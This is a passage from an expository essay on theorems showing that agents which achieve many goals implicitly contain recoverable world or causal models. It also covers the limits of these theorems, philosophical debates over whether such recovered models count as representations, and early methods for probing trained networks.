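The agents failed completely at some goals at every depth and with every amount of training, but the recovered models were still fairly accurate. With goals of depth 50, the models' average error was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. The researchers also measured the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate stayed within 4%. The average error fell roughly as one over the square root of that depth, the same rate as in the theorem.

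However, asking the *same* agent deeper questions soon stopped reducing the error. For the most experienced agents, the error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 200, and stayed there up to depth 600.

The likely reason is that every agent in the experiment was built around a model. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with those estimates. The extraction program couldn't see the estimates, but it could recover them, including their mistakes, from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues note a version of their theorem in which the same questions recover an agent's own model if the agent is nearly optimal *according to that model*. The remaining error also fits this explanation. It was 0.155 after 500 steps of experience, 0.072 after 2,000 and 0.035 after 8,000, so it roughly halved each time the experience quadrupled, as the error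 in an estimated frequency does.

The experiment therefore shows that the method can find a model in agents already known to have one. It provides no evidence about whether agents trained without a model acquire one anyway.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) comes closer to testing that. Its agent controlled a simulated two-jointed arm and trained by a model-free method on only four goals, each a fingertip position. For each goal, the agent's network estimated how well every action would turn out. The researchers recovered a model of the arm from these estimates, called Q-values, and trained a new policy inside it. That policy was close to optimal on new tasks, including reaching particular joint angles and a particular velocity, although the original agent had trained only on positions. When they varied the network's size, the agents that performed better also tended to contain more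 accurate models. However, Q-values show how much better one action is than another, so they provide more information than an outsider would get from watching only the arm's movements.

### Agents that look only one step ahead

The bound in the theorem is useless at depth 1, and Richens and colleagues prove that no other method could do better. Their Theorem 2 concerns *myopic* agents, which pursue only goals for the next step. Even if such an agent is optimal for every goal of this kind, its choices are consistent with any value from 0 to 1 for any single transition probability.

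A myopic robot that wants to be through the door at the next step might have to choose between pushing and kicking it. If it pushes, the outsider learns only that pushing works at least as often as kicking. The probabilities of success could be 0.3 and 0.1, or 0.9 and 0.8. The proof uses an extreme version of this ambiguity, a world in which all actions have the same effect. Every choice is optimal in such a world, so any pattern of choices is compatible with it, whatever its probabilities are.

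The argument does not depend on worlds in which actions make no difference, which could be dismissed as rare exceptions like those the 2024 theorem sets aside. Suppose that the robot's action matters only one time in a million, and that otherwise a lottery picks the next state regardless of the action. The best action for every next-step goal is still the same as if the action always mattered, whatever the lottery's odds.

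Longer goals avoid this problem because they let the robot bet on the result of a later action. When it chooses between flashing the light and sounding the horn, it compares success and failure for the same push, rather than a push with a kick. Even a single attempt, at depth 3, shows whether the push's probability of success is above one half.

The medical assistant in the 2024 theorem also makes only one decision at a time, yet its diagnoses reveal exact probabilities. This is possible because the outsider mixes interventions in proportions she chooses, so she can compare the unknown probability with a known one. When the environment stays fixed, the comparison has to come from repeated attempts.

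### New goals and new environments

When an agent sees the full state, the transition function gives the effects of the agent's actions, so it contains some causal knowledge. But it need not show how the variables *within* a state influence each other.

Suppose a ward manager decides each morning whether to open the windows. The state of the ward is whether a patient takes painkillers that day and whether she is ill. The next day's state follows the table from the painkiller survey if the windows stay closed, and a different table if they are open.

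With these two tables, the manager can plan perfectly for any goal, such as eventually having the patient ill without painkillers one day and well the next. The direction of causation doesn't affect these plans, because networks with the arrow in either direction can produce the same two tables. An outsider therefore couldn't discover the direction from the manager's choices, no matter how many goals the outsider set.

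Then a new rule puts every patient on painkillers. How many of them will now be ill depends on the direction of causation, which the manager cannot infer from its perfect record. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals, and they suggest that agents' abilities may form a hierarchy that matches Pearl's hierarchy of questions. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) likewise treats the range of an agent's goals and its robustness to changed environments as separate.

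The first half of this comparison is secure, because the ward example shows that an agent can succeed at every goal without the full causal graph. The second half relies on the 2024 theorem and its extensions, which use a different set-up and a much larger family of shifts.

The gap between the two kinds of generality also depends on what the agent can do. If the manager could hand out painkillers itself, its goals could include doing so and then seeing whether the patient is ill. Its transition function would then have to include the effect of handing them out, and so the information needed under the new rule. An agent that could set every variable separately would need much of the causal model just to achieve its goals. Most agents can change only a few things in their surroundings, so the gap is wider for them.

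### How much a single goal reveals

Few agents need to pursue a goal such as getting through a door on at most fifteen of fifty pushes. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider this class of goals unnatural. They ask what an agent reveals if it has a single ordinary goal, collecting as much reward as possible. Each state carries a fixed reward, and the agent maximises its total reward over a limited time, its total reward with later rewards discounted, or its long-run average reward.

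They measure the answer in bits. The outsider starts out knowing the rewards but nothing about the environment, and regards every possible transition function as equally likely. Then she learns which policy is optimal. If there are N states and A actions, she gains exactly

N log₂ A bits

of information about the environment. The amount is the same for every reward function, except one that gives all states the same reward.

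For example, a robot might move between a warm room and a cold one and get a reward for being in the warm one. In each room it can press a red or a blue button, and the best button is the one more likely to lead to the warm room. Two choices in each of two rooms make four possible policies, and by symmetry each is optimal in a quarter of all possible environments. Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the possible environments to a quarter, which is two bits of information.

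The general proof uses the same symmetry. For any two policies, swapping the effects of the actions on which they differ turns every environment where the first policy is best into one where the second is best, without changing the total volume of environments. Since environments where policies tie for best have zero volume, the Aᴺ policies divide the space of environments into equal parts.

This result is consistent with Theorem 2, even though it also holds for an agent that maximises reward only at the next step, provided that the agent might start in any state. The two results measure different things. Before the outsider learns the policy, the chance that the red button leads from the cold room to the warm one could be anything from 0 to 1, with an average of 1/2. Learning that red is the best button in the cold room gives her information, because the average rises to 2/3, but she still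 can't rule out any value from 0 to 1.

An optimal policy for one goal contains much less information than a full model of the environment. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the transition function consists of 1,900 independent probabilities, while the whole policy can be written down in about 46 bits and so can't reveal more than that. An agent with many goals can reveal much more because it has a different policy for each goal.

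Harwood and colleagues assume that the policy is exactly optimal, deterministic and memoryless. They leave open how much an outsider could learn from a nearly optimal policy. The figure also depends on the outsider's initial ignorance. Their proof allows her to consider some environments more likely than others, but only if swapping the effects of two actions in any one state never changes how likely she considers an environment. Real environments are more regular than this condition allows. Someone who already knows that each button does the same thing in both rooms learns nothing from the robot's choice in the second room once she has seen its choice in the first.

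The outsider learns something about the building from the robot's policy only because she also knows that pressing red is optimal there. A robot built to press red everywhere would do so in any building, so she could learn nothing about the building from its behaviour alone. The 2025 theorem likewise assumes that the agent succeeds. It applies equally to an agent that learned how its environment works, one whose designer built that knowledge in, and one that meets the bound by luck, though luck becomes less plausible with each additional goal.

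## Random choices, hidden states and what memory must hold

The 2025 theorem about agents with many goals assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the true state of its environment. Few agents meet both conditions. A robot may break ties with a random number, and it usually sees only the part of the building in front of its camera. If the theorem's conclusion depended on these assumptions, an agent might be able to act well without a model by randomising or by working from partial information.

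### Choosing at random

In the stiff-door example, the outsider raises k until the robot switches from the horn to the light. A robot that chooses at random has no single switching point. It might sound the horn 80% of the time at one value of k and 30% of the time at the next, so the outsider has to repeat each question to estimate these percentages.

Aran Nayebi, in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, works out how much a good agent can randomise by treating each such choice as a bet between two options. Let the better option succeed with probability u₁ and the worse one with probability u₂, and let w be the probability that the agent picks the worse one. The agent then succeeds with probability

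(1 − w)u₁ + wu₂ = u₁ − w(u₁ − u₂)

The best possible policy succeeds with probability u₁. Regret here is the proportional loss, so dividing by u₁ and subtracting from 1 gives

regret = w × (u₁ − u₂) / u₁

If the options succeed with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 and the agent makes the wrong bet one time in ten, it succeeds 74% of the time instead of 80%. Its regret is 0.1 × 0.6/0.8 = 0.075. Conversely, an agent with a regret of at most 0.075 on this bet can choose wrongly at most one time in ten. When the options are nearly equal, low regret puts little limit on how often the agent chooses wrongly. With probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, an agent that always made the wrong bet would have a regret of only 0.04.

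Cifuentes proves that the 2025 result still holds when choices are random, provided the failure rate δ is below one half. In the door goals, the chances of the two alternatives add up to 1, so the robot must choose the better alternative more than half of the time whenever that alternative's chance of success exceeds 1/(2(1 − δ)), which is 0.56 for δ = 0.1. With ten pushes, the horn's chance is 0.62 at k = 2 and the light's is 0.65 at k = 3. The robot can give the wrong signal up to about a quarter of the time at these two values of k, but its more frequent signal must still change from the horn to the light at k = 3.

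The limit of one half comes from a robot that tosses a fair coin at every k. It succeeds half of the time, and no policy can have a success rate above 1, so its failure rate never exceeds one half. Its choices reveal nothing about the door. The original theorem covered agents with any failure rate below 1, so randomising lets a fairly unreliable agent do without information about the door.

For m attempts at the door, Cifuentes's error bound is

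|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P)L / m ) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

With 50 attempts, P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, this gives 0.11, compared with 0.07 for an agent that never randomises. The error still falls as one over the square root of the depth, but L grows without limit as δ approaches one half.

Cifuentes shows that a much smaller family of goals is enough for agents that never randomise. Each goal offers a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures, like the questions in the 2025 experiment. An optimal robot's answers at the stiff door narrow the probability to between about 0.245 and 0.302. The error is of order (log n)/n for runs of up to n pushes, and falls much faster than 1/√n. This proof too requires a failure rate below one half, though Cifuentes thinks the restriction is probably unnecessary.

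### Agents that fail at some goals

These bounds apply only if the agent does well enough at every goal in the family. Nayebi's first theorem limits only the average regret, and it also allows random choices. To estimate each transition's probability, the outsider adds up the robot's probabilities of sounding the horn over all values of k, subtracts ½, and divides by m. The average error of her estimates over all transitions is at most of order 1/√m plus a multiple of the average regret.

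The second term doesn't shrink as the goals get deeper, because an average allows an agent to do very badly on a few transitions at any depth. The average also includes every conceivable transition, and in a large environment nearly all of these are very unlikely. With 1,000 states, estimating every probability as zero would give an average error of only 0.001. A small average error is therefore weak evidence that the agent's choices contain information about the transitions that matter.

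In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analyse transitions one at a time. They first prove that if a suboptimal agent chooses its actions without randomness, based only on the goal and the present state, it will exceed any given failure rate below 1 on some deep enough goal. This happens because small shortfalls multiply. If a robot completes each step 95% as often as an optimal robot, it will complete fifty such steps in a row only about 8% as often.

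Lu and colleagues therefore certify each transition separately, using only goals that depend on it. For a certified transition, the error is of order 1/n plus a term of order δ. However, the outsider must already know a transition's probability, or have a good estimate of it, to decide whether the transition passes. The method could help audit an agent in a simulator, but an outsider couldn't use it to explore an unknown environment. It also covers only agents that never randomise.

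### Seeing only part of the environment

Cifuentes also proves that his theorem for random policies holds, with the same error bound, when the agent sees only observations that depend on the state in some way, and these may even be useless. In a building where every place looks the same, the choices of a sufficiently successful robot would still reveal the probability of getting through the door.

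This is possible because the goals are about the true states, not what the robot sees, so the robot may succeed without noticing. There is also no deadline, so a blindfolded robot that moves at random will eventually have pushed the door in the corridor ten times. Its chance of getting through at most k times is then the same as for a robot that can see. Only the first decision, between the light and the horn, requires any information.

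If the goals were about observations instead, a robot in a building where everything looks the same could be optimal without knowing anything about the door. Cifuentes leaves open which transition probabilities an outsider could recover in that case. A penalty for slowness might also invalidate the result, because wandering at random would no longer be the best way to achieve the goals.

Randomising can sometimes replace memory. Imagine two rooms that look identical, where the way forward is the left door in the first room and the right door in the second. A robot that has no memory and always picks the same door will never get through both. One that chooses at random will eventually get through, but only because it can keep trying.

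### Two histories and one bet

In Nayebi's theorems about hidden states, the agent gets a single chance and has to predict only what it will observe. He defines a *test* as a fixed sequence of actions together with an event the agent might observe as a result, such as pushing a door and seeing the room beyond. The agent first bets on whether the event will happen. The same actions then follow whichever way it bet, so the bet measures only its ability to predict.

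Suppose a robot returns to a corridor in the evening. On some days it has passed a caretaker on his way to lock up. The corridor looks the same either way, but its door opens with probability 0.2 if the robot has passed the caretaker and 0.8 if it hasn't (the numbers are invented).

If the robot's memory is in the same state on days with and without the caretaker, its probability q of betting that the door will open must be the same on both. It is then wrong with probability 1 − q on days without him and q on days with him. These average to one half whatever q is, so randomising doesn't help. By the formula for regret, the robot's average regret is ½ × 0.6/0.8 = 0.375. A robot with a lower average regret on these two histories must be in a different internal state after each.

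The general theorem uses pairs of histories that end with the same observation. A test separates a pair by a margin γ if the event has a probability of at least ½ + γ after one history and at most ½ − γ after the other. Draw a pair and a test at random, and let a be the probability that the test separates the pair although the agent's memory is the same after both histories. Then

average regret ≥ a × 2γ / (1 + 2γ)

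With γ = 0.3, the last factor is 0.375, as in the example. So for an agent with an average regret of 0.02, at most about 5% of draws can involve confusing a pair that the test separates.

The theorem assumes that the agent's past affects its bets only through its memory, and that some of the tests it faces separate the histories. The agent doesn't have to be optimal. Its memory doesn't have to be as small as possible either, although Wentworth's version of the good regulator theorem required that.

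This constrains the agent's internal states more directly than the extraction theorems do. In those theorems, the outsider can compute the model from a system's choices without knowing anything about its internal states. Here, an engineer who found the robot's memory identical on both kinds of day would know, without watching it act, that it could not do well at these bets. The difference in memory must also affect what the robot does, since it has to bet differently on the two kinds of day.

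But as with the frost device's memory, the two states only have to differ. A complete recording of the robot's day would be enough, even if the robot never worked out why the caretaker matters. Whether such a state represents the lock is a separate question.

The memory also doesn't have to register exact probabilities. A door that opens with probability 0.8 and one that opens with probability 0.95 call for the same bet. Nayebi proves that even perfect answers to every yes-or-no test can leave the probabilities undetermined. To recover them, he lets the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, which is the same idea as mixing an unknown intervention with a known one in the 2024 proof. With K evenly spaced lotteries for each test, the average squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most

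2 × (average regret) + 1/(4K²)

Ten lotteries and no regret give a typical error of at most 0.05. An average regret of 0.01 raises this to 0.15.

### A test with a hidden switch

Most tasks don't consist of bets on single events. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* reaches a similar conclusion for agents that collect rewards over many steps and aren't told which version of an environment they are in. Suppose two versions call for incompatible actions in a place that every good policy is likely to pass through. If the agent's expected reward is close enough to the best possible in both versions, the distribution of its memory states when it arrives there must differ between the two versions.

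The researchers tested this in a small simulated maze where a corridor leads to a fork. The goal is at the end of either the upper or the lower arm. In one version of the maze, the controls for "up" and "down" are swapped, which an agent can discover only by trying one of them. A trained network without memory reached the goal in 19% of episodes, below the 50% it could have achieved by picking an arm and sticking with it. It often failed to commit to an arm at the fork, where training on the two versions had reinforced conflicting actions. Networks with some memory of recent steps succeeded in 75% to 88% of episodes.

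The researchers then trained a *probe*, a simple predictor that estimates a chosen quantity from a network's internal activity, to tell whether the controls were swapped. When the networks first reached the fork, the probe was right 48% of the time, no better than chance, because the networks had no evidence yet. After they had tried an arm and come back, it was right at least 97% of the time for networks with memory and 50% of the time for the one without.

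The networks with memory didn't always reach the goal, probably because they were hard to train. A recurrent network, which carries its memory from step to step, reached the goal in only 78% of episodes even when the researchers specified which version of the environment it was in. The researchers built the environment to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so the experiment illustrates the theorem but doesn't show how often those assumptions hold elsewhere.

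### Distinctions that tasks do not test

The main limit, which Nayebi states, is that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish situations its goals never test. The limit also matters for distinctions that the goals rarely test. If one test in a hundred concerns the caretaker's door, forgetting the caretaker adds less than 0.004 to the robot's average regret, so a robot with an average regret of 0.01 might never remember him.

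The theorems therefore don't imply that capable agents have a general-purpose model of their surroundings. To conclude that an agent's memory must contain a particular fact, one has to show that its tasks often depend on that fact and that getting it wrong significantly worsens its performance. As in the ward example, the tests also generally don't determine how variables within the same state influence each other.

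Nayebi draws three further conclusions, each with extra assumptions:

- **Modularity.** If the tests fall into separate blocks and each block comes up often enough, the memory must preserve the distinctions needed for every block. Nayebi calls this informational modularity, but one undivided memory could satisfy it. The theorem doesn't require a separate component for each block.
- **Emotion-like variables.** Suppose that hidden conditions, such as danger and safety, can reverse the best bet on the same test after the same last observation. The memory must then differ between these conditions. Nayebi compares such memory states to emotions because they could influence behaviour across many tasks, though he makes no claim about feelings. The theorem itself establishes only that the states differ where the bets do.
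- **Convergence.** Two agents' memories must match, up to a relabelling of their states, if both agents' regret approaches zero on the same tests, the tests cover every relevant difference between histories, and neither memory contains any other distinctions. The last condition excludes any agent that remembers more than it needs.

### Why counterfactuals stay out of reach

Tasks of this kind cannot test some distinctions at all. Suppose that a robot can press a red or a blue button and that a lamp then either comes on or stays dark. Each press triggers a fresh toss of a hidden, fair coin. In one building the coin alone decides what the lamp does. In the other, the blue button reverses the result:

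| Hidden toss | First building: red | First building: blue | Second building: red | Second building: blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | On | On | On | Dark |
| Tails | Dark | Dark | Dark | On |

In both buildings, each button lights the lamp half of the time, so the two buildings have identical transition functions. Any policy has the same chance of achieving any given goal in both.

Now the robot presses red and the lamp comes on, so the toss must have been heads. If it had pressed blue instead, the lamp would have come on in the first building and stayed dark in the second. Nayebi uses an equivalent example to prove that knowing exactly what every action does is not generally enough to answer counterfactual questions. An outsider can't learn the answer from the robot's choices, because the robot would do equally well in either building. The same problem arises with the treatment that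 might do nothing, or might save half of the patients and kill the other half.

The exception is an environment without chance, where the current state and the action completely determine the next state. Anyone who knows the transition function of such an environment also knows what would have happened if the other button had been pressed.

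## From a recoverable model to an internal representation

The theorems that recover a model from an agent's choices apply to anything that chooses well enough, however it does so. Even a printed book could meet their conditions. In the painkiller example, a local intervention can leave a variable alone, fix it at 0, fix it at 1 or reverse it. Painkiller use and illness therefore have 16 combinations of interventions, which give 120 pairs to mix. Suppose a book lists the best diagnosis for each pair, with the mixing proportions in steps of one hundredth, for patients who take painkillers, patients who don't, and patients whose painkiller use is unknown. At 60 rows to a page, the book has about 200 pages. A nurse who rounds each mixture to the nearest hundredth and looks up the answer never has a regret above 0.01.

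An outsider can extract a causal model from this book by the same method as before. In the pages for the mixture of do(X = 0) and do(Y = 1), the diagnosis changes between 0.62 and 0.63 if painkillers cause the illness, and between 0.90 and 0.91 if the illness leads to painkiller use. Other pages give her the remaining probabilities to within about 0.02. (The book omits mixtures of three or more interventions, but the extraction method doesn't need them.)

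### Two verdicts on a lookup table

In Richens and Everitt's terms, the book is informationally equivalent to a causal model. They conclude that robust control requires "understanding" (their quotation marks), which they define as having learned a causal model.

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagined a similar device to show that behaviour alone does not determine whether a system is intelligent. A large team of programmers lists every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's replies are sensible. A judge then exchanges typed messages for an hour with a machine that stores this list. After each of the judge's messages, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. Its replies are as sensible as a person's, but Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Any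 clever pun it makes is one that a programmer thought of. He compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

The book of diagnoses is also an echo if an expert compiled it, since the expert knew whether painkillers cause the illness and the nurse doesn't. But the entries could have come from trial and error, without an expert. Block's further objection, which covers that case, is that his machine lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires. He thinks this richness may involve general principles of learning and problem-solving, but he doesn't claim to know exactly what it is.

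However, something unintelligent can still contain a model. A road map has no intelligence, but it is a model of the roads. The lookup table is more like a booklet of directions between every pair of towns. Anyone with enough patience could draw the map from the booklet, but most people wouldn't say that the booklet contains a map.

The usual reply is that no such table could exist. Block considered an estimate that his machine would need about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answered that he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, so his counterexample only had to be possible. He also considered a definition, inspired by the AI researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, of intelligence as responding sensibly without exponential growth in computation. He replied that this definition already appeals to what happens inside the machine and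 so concedes his point. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later response to Block, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes.

Size matters more here than it did for Block, because the question is whether real trained networks have causal models. With ten two-valued variables, the book would need about 54 trillion rows, whereas a causal network in which each variable has at most three parents needs at most 80 probabilities. A learner couldn't practise every row either, so it would need a way to work out answers for mixtures it had never met. Shortening the book to the 5,120 switching points that the outsider uses would leave the reader to calculate most of the diagnoses, and the obvious way to do that is to reconstruct the network first.

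A system of ordinary size that met the theorem's conditions for ten variables would therefore almost certainly store something far more compact than a table. This compact form need not be a causal graph, because many programs can compute the same answers. In some of these programs, each stored number might combine the effects of several mechanisms.

### What the outsider contributes

One could also object that the model comes from the extraction method rather than the agent. The outsider supplies the list of variables, the utility function and the formula p = 1/(2q), while the agent supplies only the point where it switches.

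Suppose the outsider applies the same formula to two assistants, one trained in a town where painkillers cause the illness and one in a town where the illness leads to painkiller use. She gets 0.8 from the first and 0.55 from the second. Only the assistants differ, so the information about the direction of causation must come from them. The outsider contributes the form of the answer by dividing the world into variables and writing the result as a graph. *General agents contain world models* likewise stresses that one algorithm, given only the policy, works for every agent and environment that meets the paper's conditions. The algorithm does rely on goals that the outsider has expressed in terms of known states.

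Probes are more open to the objection, because researchers train them on examples labelled with the quantity they are looking for. If a network merely passes on a list of a patient's symptoms, a powerful enough probe could learn to diagnose illness accurately from that list, even though the network had never done so. For this reason, Richens and colleagues warn that it can be unclear whether the model is in the agent, in the probe or in both together. Researchers can reduce the risk by using a very simple probe, or by training the same probe on an untrained network for comparison.

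The outsider must also know the goal. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* describes the problem of *value equivalence*, in which different environments can have the same best policy and the same Q-values, because an estimate of how good an action is doesn't reveal where the action leads. The paper solves this by using many goals, and its equivalence is between the environment's transition function and the Q-values, policies *and rewards* for all the goals together. Strictly speaking, then, an agent's behaviour is equivalent to a model only when combined with a description of what the agent is trying to achieve.

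Researchers differ in how much they infer from such results. Harwood and colleagues explicitly make no claim about the form an internal model must take. Cifuentes writes that randomising agents "still have to learn a representation" of their environment, but his proof shows only that an outsider can estimate the environment's probabilities from the agents' choices.

### What makes a state a representation

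Philosophers of mind have proposed stricter tests. One, *structural correspondence*, requires that parts of the system correspond to parts of the thing represented and that the relations among them match, as distances on a map match distances on the ground. William Ramsey, in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), treats models of this kind as genuine representations, but doubts that a system represents something merely because the system's dispositions reflect it.

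A causal network stored in a computer has the right structure, unlike the book of diagnoses. Suppose that painkillers cause the illness and that a better batch reduces the proportion of users who fall ill from 70% to 60%. This changes one probability in the network, but in the book it changes 12 diagnoses in the mixture of do(X = 1) and do(Y = 0) alone, as well as others elsewhere, and nothing marks these entries as belonging together.

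Correspondence alone is too easy to find to establish an internal representation. The mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928 that one can impose any structure on a large enough collection of objects by choosing the relations freely. For example, one could pair each variable in the network with a different page of a book and call two pages "connected" whenever an arrow joins their variables.

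Ramsey and the philosopher Nicholas Shea therefore also require that the system *use* the correspondence. In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Shea counts a correspondence only if it helps explain how the system achieves its tasks. One of his examples is the rat's hippocampus, where many cells become active only when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another, and rats seem to run through sequences of these cells when they choose a route. The match between the links among cells and the layout of the surroundings therefore helps explain how rats find their way.

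Now suppose someone draws the correct causal network on the last page of the book of diagnoses, but the nurse never turns to that page. The book then contains a causal model in the structural sense, but the model plays no part in any diagnosis. A program that calculates each diagnosis from the network would use the model. The program, the book with the drawing and the book without it all give the same answers, so no theorem about behaviour can distinguish them. Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They concede that their theorem doesn't show that the agent plans with the model, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

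They do claim that a sufficiently capable agent must encode a world model in its activations, because its activations determine its policy. But this follows only for the activations across all possible questions, taken together. A nurse who looks up one row sees one diagnosis, and a network that answers one question might likewise compute only what that question requires. Nayebi's memory theorem does constrain an agent's state at a single moment, but it requires only that the state differ after certain histories.

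A representation must also be capable of being wrong. A map with a missing road is inaccurate, whereas smoke cannot be inaccurate about the fire that causes it. It is hard to say what would count as a mistake in a model that an outsider has inferred only from choices. Suppose an assistant switches diagnosis at q = 0.625 in a town where the illness leads to painkiller use. The assistant may wrongly represent painkillers as harmful. But the same choices would also fit a correct model if the assistant valued a correct diagnosis of "well" more than a correct diagnosis of "ill", or calculated badly.

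Shea uses the system's history to distinguish such cases. Roughly, a state represents the condition that explains why relying on that state led to success in the past. If painkillers were harmless while the assistant was learning, and a bad batch later arrives without warning, the state that represents them as harmless is now wrong. But applying this account requires knowing which state this is and how the assistant uses it, and the theorems do not identify either.

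Virgo and colleagues also allow for mistaken beliefs, because an observer can interpret a thermostat as having a model of an environment it isn't in. But they think it makes little sense to ask which interpretation is correct, unless the question is about something outside the system, such as its designer's intention. On Shea's account, by contrast, the answer depends partly on how the system works.

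### The environment's model and the agent's own

An older tradition of inferring beliefs from choices does not assume that the beliefs are true. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage considered a person who can rank all possible actions, where an action is any rule that assigns an outcome to each state of the world. He proved that if her ranking obeys certain axioms of consistency, there is exactly one set of probabilities, and essentially one utility function, for which she always prefers the action with the higher expected utility. For example, one could offer her a choice between £10 if a patient is ill and £10 if a ball drawn from an urn is red. If she is indifferent when 45% of the balls are red, her probability that the patient is ill is 0.45.

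Theorists call this a *representation theorem*, but "representation" here means only that expected utility correctly describes her ranking, not that anything in her head stands for a probability.

Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, proved a similar theorem for causal beliefs. Their decision maker ranks interventions, including conditional ones such as "if the patient is ill, withdraw the painkillers". She is indifferent to adding a step that she considers redundant. Suppose a doctor believes that painkillers are making a patient ill and that he would recover without them. She will be indifferent between only withdrawing the painkillers and also curing the illness directly. A doctor who instead believes that the illness leads to painkiller use will prefer to do both.

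The theorem has five axioms:

- *Cancellation*: if two lists of actions prescribe the same interventions, the same number of times, in every possible situation, her preferences between matching items can't all favour the same list.
- *Model uniqueness*: she may be uncertain about background circumstances, but not about how the variables depend on them and on each other.
- *Definiteness*: after any intervention, every other variable has at least one value that she would consider it redundant to impose.
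- *Centeredness*: setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing.
- *Recursivity*: no variable influences itself through a circle of other variables.

Halpern and Piermont prove that a ranking obeys these axioms if and only if it orders options by their expected utility under some causal model, with probabilities for the background circumstances. The model is unique if and only if exactly one value is redundant in each case covered by definiteness. This condition fails if the agent doesn't care about some variable. For example, a doctor who doesn't care whether patients take painkillers will rank changing this and leaving it alone equally, so her ranking doesn't show whether she thinks illness leads people to take them.

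Her causal model may also be false. A doctor who wrongly believes that painkillers cause the illness can obey all five axioms, and the theorem will correctly recover her mistaken belief. Richens and colleagues point out that such theorems therefore cannot be used to learn what an agent knows about its actual environment, and that one might even be able to fit a model and a utility function to an agent that chooses at random. Their own theorem assumes success instead of consistency, which connects the recovered model to the real environment.

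The extraction procedure can be the same in both cases because it uses only the agent's choices, not observations of the environment. If the outsider questioned the mistaken doctor about mixtures of do(X = 0) and do(Y = 1), the doctor would switch at 0.625, and the outsider would calculate 0.8. If the outsider knows only that the doctor acts consistently on her beliefs, the outsider has learned something about those beliefs. The outsider could treat 0.8 as a fact about the illness only if she knew that the doctor's decisions were good.

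Richens and colleagues state this alternative for agents with many goals. They replace the true probabilities of success with the probabilities according to the agent's own model, M:

P_M(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P_M(best possible policy succeeds)

The same algorithm then recovers M, with the same error bound. This requires less of the agent than Savage's theorem does. The agent only has to reveal what it would do for each goal, rather than how it ranks every possible action, and it can plan imperfectly. However, the condition amounts to assuming that the agent has a model, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge, so the result can only identify which model it has.

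Without that assumption, an outsider could attribute a model to a malfunction. Suppose the robot at the stiff door has a broken horn and flashes its light whatever goal it is given. If the light stands for getting through at most k times, this is the best policy according to a model in which the door never opens. The outsider can expose the fault by swapping the signals, so that the light stands for getting through *more than* k times. The robot still flashes the light, which would be the best choice only if the door nearly always opened. No single model fits both sets of responses. A varied family of goals can thus rule out many accidental interpretations, though a complete lookup table would still pass.

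### Whether editing internal states begs the question

Experiments that edit a network's internal state, like the one on Othello, seem to provide the missing evidence that the network uses its model. But Richens and colleagues object in a footnote that using such tests to establish that an agent has a world model "risks circular reasoning". To pass, the network has to behave well after interventions on its supposed model. By the 2024 theorem, a system that behaves well after interventions has a causal model. So anyone who assumes that the network will adapt in this way has already assumed that it has a causal model.

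But an experimenter doesn't have to assume that the network will adapt to an edit. She can edit a state and check whether the outputs change correctly. If they do, that is evidence that the network uses the state as a model, while no change or a nonsensical output would count against that claim.

The reasoning does become circular if researchers use the same result both to choose a pattern and to show what it represents. Suppose they try editing a thousand patterns of activity in the medical assistant's network and pick the one that changes the diagnoses correctly. They name it the "illness state" and cite the correct changes as proof that the network represents illness. With so many candidates, one might have worked by chance. They can avoid this by choosing the pattern with one group of patients and testing it on another.

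The footnote also treats two kinds of intervention as nearly equivalent. The 2024 theorem requires low regret after every local intervention on the environment, whereas an editing experiment changes a few states inside the agent. An agent can therefore pass the experiment without meeting the theorem's condition, and the experiment may not test causal knowledge at all.

Suppose that illness leads to painkiller use and that the assistant infers illness from painkillers. Inside the assistant, the painkiller state then influences the illness state, the reverse of the direction in the world. Researchers edit the painkiller state from "no" to "yes". The assistant's estimate of the chance that the patient is ill should rise from 20% to 70% if the edit is equivalent to *seeing* that she takes painkillers, but to 45% if it is equivalent to somebody *putting* her on them whether or not she is ill.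 An assistant that had learned only the correlation would give 70%, and its outputs would appear to change correctly. A better experiment would first tell the assistant that everyone has been put on painkillers, and then check whether editing the painkiller state still changes its diagnosis.

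## What has been found inside trained networks

Researchers can read and change every number that a small network computes, so they can test directly whether it has internal states that represent something and whether it uses them. Most of the networks they have studied play board games, solve puzzles or give street directions. In these simple worlds, researchers know the correct model in advance and can compare it with what they find in the network.

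### Reading activations and editing them

A network turns its input into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called its *activations*. To train a probe, which is a small predictor, researchers run the network on many inputs and record the activations of one layer. They label each recording with the property they are looking for, such as whether the patient is ill. Then they fit the probe to some of the recordings and test it on the rest.

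Suppose that one layer of the medical assistant has only two activations, a₁ and a₂, and that the best probe calculates

score = a₁ − 2a₂

and reads "ill" whenever the score is positive. For a patient with activations (3, 1), the score is 1, so the probe reads "ill". If the probe is right about nearly all new patients, the layer contains information about illness. To check whether the information merely came in with the input, researchers also probe an untrained network or the input itself.

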